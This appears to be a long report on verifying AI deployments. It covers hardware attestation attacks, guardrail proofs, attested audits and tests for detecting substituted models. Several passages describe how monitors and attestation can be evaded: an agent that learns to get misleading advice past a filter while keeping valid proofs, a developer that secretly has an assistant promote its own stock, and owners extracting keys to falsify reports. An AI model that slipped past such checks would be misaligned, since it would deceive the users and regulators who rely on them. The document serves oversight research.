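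In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* reported that someone who controls a server and can add hardware to it can make Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments accept out-of-date memory contents. Intel had already listed this in its paper as something it does not protect against.

The November findings, Mior and Skyfall, are attacks on protections that AMD does promise. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both let someone who controls an AMD server's hypervisor read protected memory. If that person also controls the firmware that starts the machine, Mior lets them alter the memory and falsify attestation reports. The researchers demonstrated both attacks in laboratory tests, with Mior tested on a single chip. AMD lists a first set of fixes dated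 August 12. It planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. In the cloud, the threat is a rogue provider, but the owner of a device already controls its hypervisor and start-up firmware.

In July 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client can verify a genuine TEE and still send its data to a different, compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the client's connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is now adding mathematical verification to its standards for such connections. SC Media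 attributes the problem to the protocol's focus on which software runs, not where it runs. A regulator needs to know both, because it can't learn anything about the factory's server from a valid attestation of a different one.

### The owner's advantage

Schneier rejects the makers' defence that these attacks need physical access, writing that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is a fair criticism of how companies market the technology, since a cloud provider's staff can reach the hardware too. But those staff work under supervision in a building full of other people's machines, whereas the factory's owner can work on its own server for as long as it likes without anyone outside knowing.

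The consequences depend on what the verifier uses the chip for. A vendor that uses the Weight Custody Manifest could permanently lose control of the weights. A regulator could be left without reliable evidence, because an owner with an extracted attestation key could falsely report that the approved model and wrapper were running.

These attacks are harder than the price of the parts suggests, because the people who discovered them are specialists and most factories employ nobody with their skills. An owner who merely finds the safety wrapper annoying is unlikely to attempt one. If the chip maker's fixes are in place, attestation is also still useful against an employee with an administrator's password or a hacker who has taken over the operating system. It is much less useful against an army or a large company with a strong reason to deceive, and a foreign state would worry most about those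 owners.

### Guards, seals, inspections and revoked keys

NVIDIA assumes that its customers will provide some physical security. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and separate networks for managing the machines. These measures make tampering harder, but they again require trusting whoever runs the building. KU Leuven (2025), announcing an earlier finding about Intel and AMD servers, named maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of physical access. The guards at the factory work for the owner. Guards who worked for someone else could help there, but it isn't possible to post one beside every phone or drone.

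A tamper-evident case shows damage if someone opens it but does not stop them from doing so. The evidence is useful only if someone trustworthy inspects the case, and by then the owner may have copied the weights or used the machine for months. The case also shows nothing about what happened to the machine before the case was fitted. Some proposals for international agreements call for new chips that are themselves tamper-resistant.

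An inspector can open the machine to look for added hardware, and can confirm that the server giving the attestation is the one in the room. But KU Leuven says the attack it announced can leave no trace, so an inspector who finds nothing cannot rule out that someone extracted the keys before the visit. The equipment for that attack costs under $50, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. The owner can also tamper with the machine after the inspector leaves. Regular visits are possible for a few large servers but not for millions of phones.

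When a chip maker learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate remotely, and verifiers that check for revocation will reject evidence signed with that key. NVIDIA runs a service for checking whether certificates are still valid. But somebody first has to discover the theft, and an owner who has secretly extracted a key from its own machine has no reason to report it. If the weakness is in the chip's design, the maker could revoke the keys of every affected machine, but verifiers would then also reject evidence from honest owners' machines.

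If firmware can fix a flaw, a verifier can require the fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which concerns an earlier flaw, lists the lowest version number that an attestation should show on each family of processors after the fix. A verifier can reject anything older, so the owner has to install the update to pass the check. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that requires physical access, which the company fixed as an extra layer of defence even though it was outside AMD's stated scope. AMD has no such fix for TEE.fail, so no version number reported by an AMD server can rule it out.

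## Proof-of-Guardrail: showing that a safety filter ran

A system called Proof-of-Guardrail addresses the last of the four questions, whether a safety filter screened a particular answer. An attestation of what a server loaded at start-up does not show this.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, published the Proof-of-Guardrail system in March in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a filter or set of rules that limits what an AI system may say or do. The system is meant to guard against developers who advertise a guardrail and then skip, misconfigure or weaken it. Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* adds that a developer might turn one off to save money.

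Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives a fictional example. A financial assistant advertises fact-checked answers, but its developer has disabled the fact-checker and secretly instructed the assistant to promote the developer's own stock. Users see only the advice. Publishing the whole assistant would expose this, but developers treat their instructions and code as trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore make the filter public and let developers keep the rest private.

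### How an answer gets its proof

The public part is a wrapper program, f, which contains the filter and its settings. The private part is the agent, an AI system that can use tools as well as write answers. They work together as follows:

1. The developer starts f inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which records the program's measurement, m.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running program. Since this happens after the measurement, m is the same whatever the agent contains.
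3. A user sends a request, x. The wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the filter to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. This produces a response, r.
4. The wrapper computes one hash from the request and the response: d = Hash(x, r).
5. The TEE signs an attestation that contains m and d, and the user receives it with the response.

The user then makes three checks, none of which needs a connection to the developer:

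- The signature must lead back to the company that runs the TEE platform.
- The measurement m must match the published wrapper program.
- The value d must match the hash that the user computes from the request and the response.

The third check ties the attestation to one exchange. Without the second check, d does not show that the answer was filtered, because any program could hash an unfiltered answer. The user, or someone the user trusts, has to read the source code of f to confirm that it filters every response before hashing it.

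The user can compute the expected value of m from the developer's released program, or first rebuild the program from source, as Debian's rebuilders do. The value changes with every version, which is presumably why the one in the paper's sample conversation differs from the one on the project page.

Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and send messages on its owner's behalf. They put the filter in a relay inside the TEE and made that relay OpenClaw's only route to a language model. They also connected the agent to the messaging service Telegram, where users can ask it for an attestation. In one exchange, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it and provides an attestation for its answer.

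This chat version hashes only the response. The attestation shows that the filtered program produced those words, but not which question they answered.

### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the filter's code, and verification failed in all 10 trials. They also altered the attestation in 100 trials and the response in another 100, and the checks caught every change. These results mainly confirm that the software works as designed, since any sound hash or signature would reveal such changes. The tests did not include a malicious agent trying to bypass the filter from inside the TEE.

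The team measured delays with two filters. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, screened examples from ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and AI systems. Loki, an open-source tool, checked factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 screens for safety | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
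| Agent responds in the safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki checks facts | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent responds in the fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The slowdown is much larger than the 3% or less that Asad and Grunseid measured for well-tuned models on protected GPUs. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the relays that carry network traffic in and out of the TEE. Their program used those relays constantly because all its models ran elsewhere.

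The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. Amazon's TEE has to hold the filter's entire software environment in memory, including an operating system kernel, so it needs a larger machine. A company could easily afford this, but it is a steep increase for a hobbyist running a small chatbot.

### A filter that ran and a filter that works

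Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety, and their measurements support the warning. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.59).

Suppose the filter screens 100 unsafe items, mixed with safe ones in the same proportion as in the test. It catches 54 and misses 46. If those 54 are 59% of everything it flags, it flags about 92 items, of which about 38 are safe. The paper also reports that the filter passed 89% of safe items, so the mix would include roughly 340 of them.

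| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Safe items | 38 | about 300 | about 340 |

The filter passes nearly 350 items, and about 13% of them are unsafe. If these were an agent's answers, every one could carry a valid attestation, because the filter ran on each. A user who took the attestation as a sign of safety would be wrong for about one answer in eight.

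Unsafe items are probably rarer in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 items were unsafe and the filter's error rates stayed the same, the filter would miss 46 unsafe items and wrongly flag about 1,100 safe ones. An operator who receives many complaints about wrongly flagged items has a motive to switch the filter off quietly, and Proof-of-Guardrail would expose that.

Accuracy figures also depend on who does the testing. The F1 score combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best possible score. In Jin and colleagues' figures, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.56 on unsafe content. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing filter, reports only 0.30 for it on ToxicChat, compared with 0.26 for the newer Llama Guard 4 and 0.51 for NVIDIA's Nemotron filter. The two teams may have used different samples or settings, but neither set of results justifies assuming that an answer is safe because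 the filter ran.

Testing on examples can also miss weaknesses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied mathematical analysis to three filters that its authors had trained to detect toxic text, and found gaps in all three.

A dishonest developer can look for such gaps. The filter's code is public so that users can inspect it, but the developer can study it too, while keeping the agent private. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that has learned to get misleading advice past the filter and still supplies valid proofs. Sahara AI replies that public filters also let researchers find and fix weaknesses faster. That helps only if developers adopt the fixes and users stop accepting proofs for the old version.

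Few users will judge a filter's quality for themselves. Jin and colleagues want researchers to use shared benchmarks and attack tests to establish which open-source filters count as best practice, and they want users to demand proofs for those filters. The attestation would then show that a developer uses a filter that others have tested. Attestable Audits, a related system, ties test results to a particular model instead.

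### What the attestation leaves out

The agent's language model and the safety filter's model both ran outside the TEE. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to models hosted elsewhere. The measurement, m, covers the instruction to call Llama Guard and act on its output, but not the weights that produced the output. If Llama Guard's host had substituted a quantized version or another model, m would have stayed the same.

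Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check the outside service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine service. The certificate identifies the company that answered, but the user still has to trust that company to run the model it names. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which a model provider would supply a proof of the configuration behind each response, including the weights and hidden instructions. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

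The user also has to trust Amazon, whose Nitro Enclaves provide the TEE. Amazon runs the machine, measures the program and protects the signing key, so no separate chip maker vouches for the measurement. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the developer already relies on Amazon for hosting and no further auditor is needed. But the user is the one checking, and may have had no say in choosing Amazon.

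The private agent also poses a risk because it runs inside the TEE but is not part of the measurement. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent execute arbitrary commands there, the agent could bypass the filter while m still matched. In *ClawGuard*, an announcement of the software, Jin says the assurance holds only if this is impossible and calls the software a research prototype. The paper suggests limiting the private part to text instructions, with no executable code. This would make the proof more reliable but would limit what developers can keep secret.

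Allen and colleagues describe another way to handle private code. A language model inside a TEE could inspect the code and publish a score tied to the code's hash, without revealing the code. Users would depend on that model's judgement, which can also be wrong.

### Attested checks on what agents do

An agent can do harm by sending an email or running a command, even if its written answer is harmless. In October, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) presented *KNOX*, which checks such actions and records the results for regulators. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

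In KNOX, a planning model lists the expected tool calls for each request before the agent reads any outside material. A monitor compares each action the agent proposes with the next item on the list and blocks any that differ. If the agent proposes to send personal data to someone, a second model judges whether this complies with European or American privacy law. KNOX links all actions and verdicts in a chain of hashes, and one hardware attestation covers the whole run. A regulator who recomputes the chain can detect a missing or altered entry.

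Comparing tool calls with the list blocked every unauthorised call in the tests and allowed every expected one. This is almost true by definition, since an exact rule either matches or does not. Proof that such a rule ran is therefore close to proof that it worked, though the rule will also block harmless actions that the planner failed to foresee. The judge was less reliable. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures with two of the three agent models tested and 82% with the third, and it allowed between 90% and 96% of the lawful ones. The tools returned only placeholder responses, so these results come from simulated work.

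Duddu and colleagues close one gap in Proof-of-Guardrail by running the models inside the TEE, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The record includes hashes of the weights of the planner, agent and judge. A regulator can therefore test the judge separately, then confirm that the same version made the decisions. Recording and checking added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from the TEE itself.

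The monitor can't detect what a tool does internally. Of 100 attempted unauthorised operations, it stopped 74 alone, and restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. The tests showed that these restrictions work, but KNOX's attestation does not directly confirm that they were installed. Duddu and colleagues leave fixing this to future work.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) separately attests each run of a model and of the filters that control what private information may leave. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a single-author draft and not an adopted standard, proposes a common format for a signed receipt with hashes of the model, request and response. The receipt has a field for the version of the policy in force but none for a filter's verdict. Tsyrulnikov also cautions that a model's hash in a receipt does not by itself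 prove that the machine loaded those weights.

That caution applies to any system that measures a program once and then relies on it to report accurately. An attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up can change what the program does without changing its measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with EVOLVE, a system that alters the program during compilation so that a small monitor checks nearly every attempted memory write. If anything other than the requested operation tries to change the output, the monitor marks the run as invalid, and the attestation includes that mark.

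Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on Intel's TDX with small classifiers, the largest of which took up 29 megabytes. Requests took 7% longer on average for decision trees and about twice as long for small neural networks. EVOLVE cannot yet track what a GPU writes to its memory, so it does not work for large language models that run on GPUs.

### Moving the filter to the owner's machine

None of these tests took place on a phone or a drone. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's data centre, where the developer under suspicion had no physical access to the hardware. KNOX and EVOLVE both exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to govern models in use and finds none adequate when a state is itself deploying the model.

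On a phone, the model and filter would first have to fit inside the protected area. *FlexServe* (2026) explains why this is hard with TrustZone, Arm's long-established way of dividing a processor into a normal and a secure part. A language model needs a lot of memory, but TrustZone can reserve only about eight unbroken blocks of it. The model also needs the phone's AI accelerator, which is complex to switch between the two parts. FlexServe runs models in the secure part more efficiently and protects them, but it does not prove that a filter ran. Android's attestation could cover a wrapper, but Google has not announced such a use.

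A regulator would also need the factory's prompts and answers to recompute d, and the factory would again choose what to hand over. A chatbot's user can reject an answer that arrives without a proof, but a regulator does not receive the answers, so it would not notice if staff also ran the model outside the wrapper.

The factory could run one copy of the model behind an attested filter and another without any filter, and every attestation from the first copy would be valid. Encrypted weights and a Weight Custody Manifest would make this harder, but an open-weight model has no decryption key for the vendor to withhold.

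## Attestable Audits: tying a test result to the weights that answer

Proof-of-Guardrail can show a user that a filter ran, but not that the model behind it passed a safety test. Even if the vendor has published good results, it may now serve a later version or a smaller copy of the tested model under the same name.

The vendor's labels don't establish which version a user has. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* analyses 69,600 answers from six OpenAI model names, collected between March and May 2026. Four of the names include a date, which marks a fixed version according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI returned each answer with a code for the configuration that produced it. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. A new code may reflect a change of software or hardware rather than new weights. But an auditor who tested a model in March could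 not use the codes to confirm that users still had that model in May.

On a phone or laptop, the user has the model file, but it is usually a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*).

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents three protocols that tie a test result to the model that was tested. All three run inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), also called enclaves. The preparation protocol links a quantized copy of the model to the original, the audit protocol links a test result to the weights, and the inference protocol links both the result and the weights to a particular answer.

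### Why a quantized copy fails a hash comparison

Suppose a model has only four weights: 0.812, −0.344, 0.127 and 0.561. A 4-bit format can represent sixteen different values, so the quantization program might store one shared scale, 0.12, and a whole number from −8 to 7 for each weight. The four whole numbers would be 7, −3, 1 and 5, which the device multiplies by the scale to get 0.84, −0.36, 0.12 and 0.60. These are close to the original weights, but the quantized file has a different hash.

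Now suppose that someone else fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and then quantizes the result. With made-up hashes, a verifier would see this:

| File | Hash | Matches the tested file? | Signed link to the tested file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which the auditor tested | 3fa1 | Yes | Not needed |
| Vendor's quantized copy | b07c | No | Yes |
| Altered and quantized copy | e512 | No | No |

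A plain comparison rejects both the honest copy and the altered one. If the original weights were open, the verifier could download them and try to repeat the quantization, but it can't do this when the vendor keeps them secret.

In the preparation protocol, an enclave quantizes the model. The vendor checks the enclave's attestation, then sends the original model encrypted. The enclave hashes the model, quantizes it and hashes the result. It signs the pair of hashes, 3fa1 and b07c, and publishes the signed pair in a public log. Anyone can then accept b07c as a quantized version of 3fa1 without seeing either file. If someone put the altered model through the same process, the log would link e512 to the altered model's hash, not to 3fa1.

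The signed pair is evidence of where the quantized copy came from, but not of how it behaves. Schnabl and colleagues still suggest that a vendor could audit the quantized model, deploy the full one, and use the signed link between them to argue that the audit result is a valid approximation for the full model. Later measurements make this doubtful. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized builds of six models with their originals. In nine builds, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

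Kaya compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) than the original, 34.8% compared with 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 gave in more often than its original in a different test, and the third model showed no significant change.

Schnabl and colleagues used the Q4_K_M format in their own quantization tests, and it did comparatively well in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies. It shifted neither of the two models Kaya tried it on, and it changed judged refusal rates by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's tests. However, one of Kadadekar's six builds in this format failed the study's safety checks. It is safer to audit the exact file that will serve users, which the audit protocol allows.

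### From the test to the answer

The vendor does not want to give the auditor its weights. The auditor does not want to give the vendor the test questions, because the vendor could train the model on them. In the audit protocol, both send their files to an enclave:

1. The enclave attests to its software and to a new public key.
2. The vendor checks the attestation and sends the encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
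3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest.
4. The test program produces a single overall result, R.
5. The enclave signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test. It publishes the result and the statement, then shuts down.

The paper's pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing step, although the text says the statement also covers R. An implementation would have to pass R as well, because otherwise the signature would not protect it.

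In the inference protocol, a new enclave fetches the published statements and the vendor loads the model. The enclave hashes the model and stops if the hash does not match. The user then sends an encrypted prompt, p, and receives a reply, x, with a signed record of Hash(M), p, x and R, where M is the model and R is its test result. Unlike the attestation that Jin and colleagues designed, which identifies the filter program and the exchange, this record also identifies the weights and their test result.

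A user who gets a harmful answer can show the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car's operator proving in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had been audited. The hash check would also catch an honest mistake, such as deploying the wrong version.

The result R describes the weights as the auditor ran them, but they can behave differently with other hidden instructions or settings.

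Everyone also has to trust the maker of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on several makers' hardware, so that a verifier can choose which attestation to believe. But the weights and test questions would then be on all of those machines, so a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

### Running time, cost and accuracy

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had little memory and could not use a GPU, so the prototype used a version of the model quantized to 4 bits and ran it on four processor cores. The tests used 500 prompts each from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summarizing) and ToxicChat.

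| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave made the same four cores about 10% slower. It also more than doubled the cost, mainly because it needs a larger machine. The lack of a GPU mattered far more. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues state that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the prices they give put it at about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of the four cores without an enclave.

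The enclave version scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the GPU version. Attestable Audits attributes the difference to the lower precision and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The model lost some of those points because its answers were in the wrong format. Of the answers the program could read, it got 57.4% right.

The prototype is better evidence that the protocols work than that this copy of Llama is safe. Of the three benchmarks, only ToxicChat concerns harmful output, and its rates of 2.4% and 2.6% mean 12 and 13 toxic replies out of 500. Fewer than 2% of the prompts were jailbreak attempts, so the test could easily miss a shift in refusals like the one Kaya measured.

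### PAL\*M: audits on a GPU

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) removed the main cause of the slowness by using an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, and each signed statement can include the GPU's own attestation.

PAL\*M grew out of *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by some of the same researchers. It was built to let people check model cards, the documents in which vendors describe their models. Laminator ran a test or a training run inside Intel's SGX and signed the result together with the hash of the model file. It handled only small classifiers, the largest with under 15 million parameters.

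PAL\*M covers much more of a large model's history. These are the times for Llama 3.1 8B, with any training or test data kept on disk:

| Operation | What PAL\*M hashes, besides the model's tokenizer | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Old and new weights, method, settings | 774 s | 813 s |
| Fine-tuning | Old and new weights, data, method, settings | 258 min | 262 min |
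| MMLU test | Weights, questions, score | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | Weights, prompts, replies | 227 s | 256 s |
| Single prompt | Weights, prompt, reply | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead at under 11% for common operations, although their tables go up to 11.4% for a chat session. These percentages are shares of the total time, including the overhead. That chat session took about 13% longer than it would have without the overhead, and a single prompt took three times as long. Most of the extra time for the single prompt went on hashing 15 gigabytes of weights, which a longer session also has to do only once. None of these figures includes the slowdown from running in a confidential virtual machine.

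Large datasets may not fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after PAL\*M had hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time.

PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. With toy values of 3, 5 and 7 and the prime 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. If someone changes the second record and its value becomes 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. PAL\*M also hashes each record's position along with its contents, so swapping two records on the disk changes the result.

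PAL\*M explicitly excludes physical attacks from the threats it protects against, such as tapping the memory connection or swapping the GPU. A machine's owner is best placed to carry out these attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a proof tool to check that the protocol is secure, but the proof excludes the same attacks.

Schnabl and colleagues, by contrast, say their design withstands physical attackers because the enclave encrypts its memory. They made that claim before the TEE.fail attack on Intel's and AMD's chips, and they hope to extend the system to those chips.

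In their later work on EVOLVE, Chantasantitam and colleagues describe one attack that a start-up measurement misses. Some services use a router to choose which of several models answers a request, and an attacker who corrupts the router can send the request to the wrong model.

### A secret test on a proprietary model

The prototypes of Attestable Audits and PAL\*M used open models, which an auditor can download and test in private, so the enclave's secrecy was not strictly necessary. In November, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that did need this secrecy, because Google keeps the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret. The test ran on an H100 in Google's cloud.

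The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own private prompts. The secrecy is meant to keep test questions from leaking, and the team cites research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

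AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google. It accepted that Gemini used proprietary code the evaluators could not fully inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders can read the source of the enclave's operating system but cannot reproduce the builds, because each takes secret signing keys as input. The paper, many of whose authors work for Google, lists these gaps itself. It describes legal agreements and code review, not computing speed, as the main obstacles now.

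The pilot corresponds to Schnabl and colleagues' audit protocol. Trask and colleagues describe no equivalent of the inference protocol, so a customer who uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite today gets no evidence that the model answering is the one AVERI tested. The factory would also get no such evidence for a Gemini model on its own server.

### Fine-tuned copies and consumer devices

If the factory fine-tunes its model on its own manuals, the weights change and the published result no longer applies. PAL\*M could prove that the new model came from the audited one and identify the training data, but it could not prove that the model is still safe. In *SafeGene* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning for harmless tasks raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9% across five model families. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026)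 proposes a safety document stating that its contents apply to one release only and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must supply new evaluations.

A new audit on a GPU can be quick, as PAL\*M's nine-minute MMLU test suggests, but its result may be hard to interpret. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could also depend on the choice of benchmark or judge. A vendor could therefore pick a test that makes its model look good and get a valid attestation of the result. The hash in the record identifies the test, but someone independent still has to decide whether the test was a good one.

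Nobody has shown Attestable Audits or PAL\*M working on a phone or an ordinary laptop. The preparation and audit protocols could run in a data centre, since they are needed only once per model version. The inference protocol would have to run on the device, with the whole model in protected memory. Android's existing certificate has no field for a separate weights file. The factory's server has enough memory but no connection to the public log, so somebody would have to carry the audit statements to it.

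## Tests for substituted models: judging only from the answers

A verifier can't always get a signed record that ties an answer to the weights, like the one Attestable Audits would provide. The device may lack a suitable chip, or its owner may refuse to hand over the evidence. The verifier can still ask the system questions and compare its answers with the genuine model's.

Researchers developed these tests for online services, where many companies offer the same open-weight model and a customer who pays for it by name sees only text. A single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services, with the models set to always pick the most likely next word. No service matched the researchers' own copy on every answer, because hardware and software differ. When the researchers asked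 the models what they were, the answers gave the model family at best, and no reliable information about size or numerical precision.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a standard statistical test to check whether a service is running the reference weights. The null hypothesis is that the service gives every possible answer to a prompt with the same probability as those weights do. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the service's answers differ from answers generated with the reference weights by more than chance would explain.

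To measure the difference, the tester lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they match. Here is a made-up example:

| Source | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights | the dog ran home | the dog ran away |
| Service | a dog went home | a dog went away |

The two reference answers match in three positions, and so do the two service answers. A reference answer and a service answer match in 1.5 positions on average. The distance is the sum of the average matches within each set, minus twice the average between the sets: 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both sources gave the same mix of answers, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

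Even for an honest service, the distance will rarely be exactly zero. To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two new sets and recompute the distance. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the test rejects the null hypothesis, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The distance can be zero even when the models differ. Suppose the reference model outputs "red car" half the time and "blue bus" half the time, while the service outputs "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word is as common in each position for the service as for the reference, so the distance is zero, although the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because stricter measures require far more answers.

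The simulations used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power (the share of altered models it detects) was 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected models fine-tuned with one pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

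Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Each test cost less than a dollar. Answers from one of Perplexity's services were about as far from the reference as those of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI's services all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

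A failed test does not identify the cause. The company may have quantized the model, added a watermark or implemented a setting incorrectly. *KBF* (2026), which presents another test of this kind, takes a failure to show only that the answers are inconsistent with the reference under the tested conditions.

### Resellers

The results are worse for companies that resell access to other companies' models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained a program to recognise models by features such as their accuracy and the length of their reasoning steps. The program attributed 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service to GPT-5. For two of the ten resellers tested, the figures were 13% and 35%.

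Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers that get round regional restrictions, and found 17 of them in use in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On some safety tests the resold model's harmfulness score was nearly twice the official model's, and on others it was lower. A researcher who measured safety through such a reseller could publish a result about the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and that a pass does not show which model will answer later requests.

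### Quantized copies

A quantized copy is harder to detect than a different model because it gives much the same answers. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit quantized copies. The programs were correct about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same approach had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores also differed little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam questions, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

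Cai and colleagues also tried Gao's test on 8-bit copies. With smaller models, it detected fewer than 20% of them, even when the copy generated every answer. That is far below the 77.4% median, which also covered 4-bit copies and watermarks. The test did better on larger models, but no better than chance when the copy generated only a fifth of the answers.

Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next word, gave a stronger signal. But many services do not provide them, and the tester needs the genuine weights to compute the expected values.

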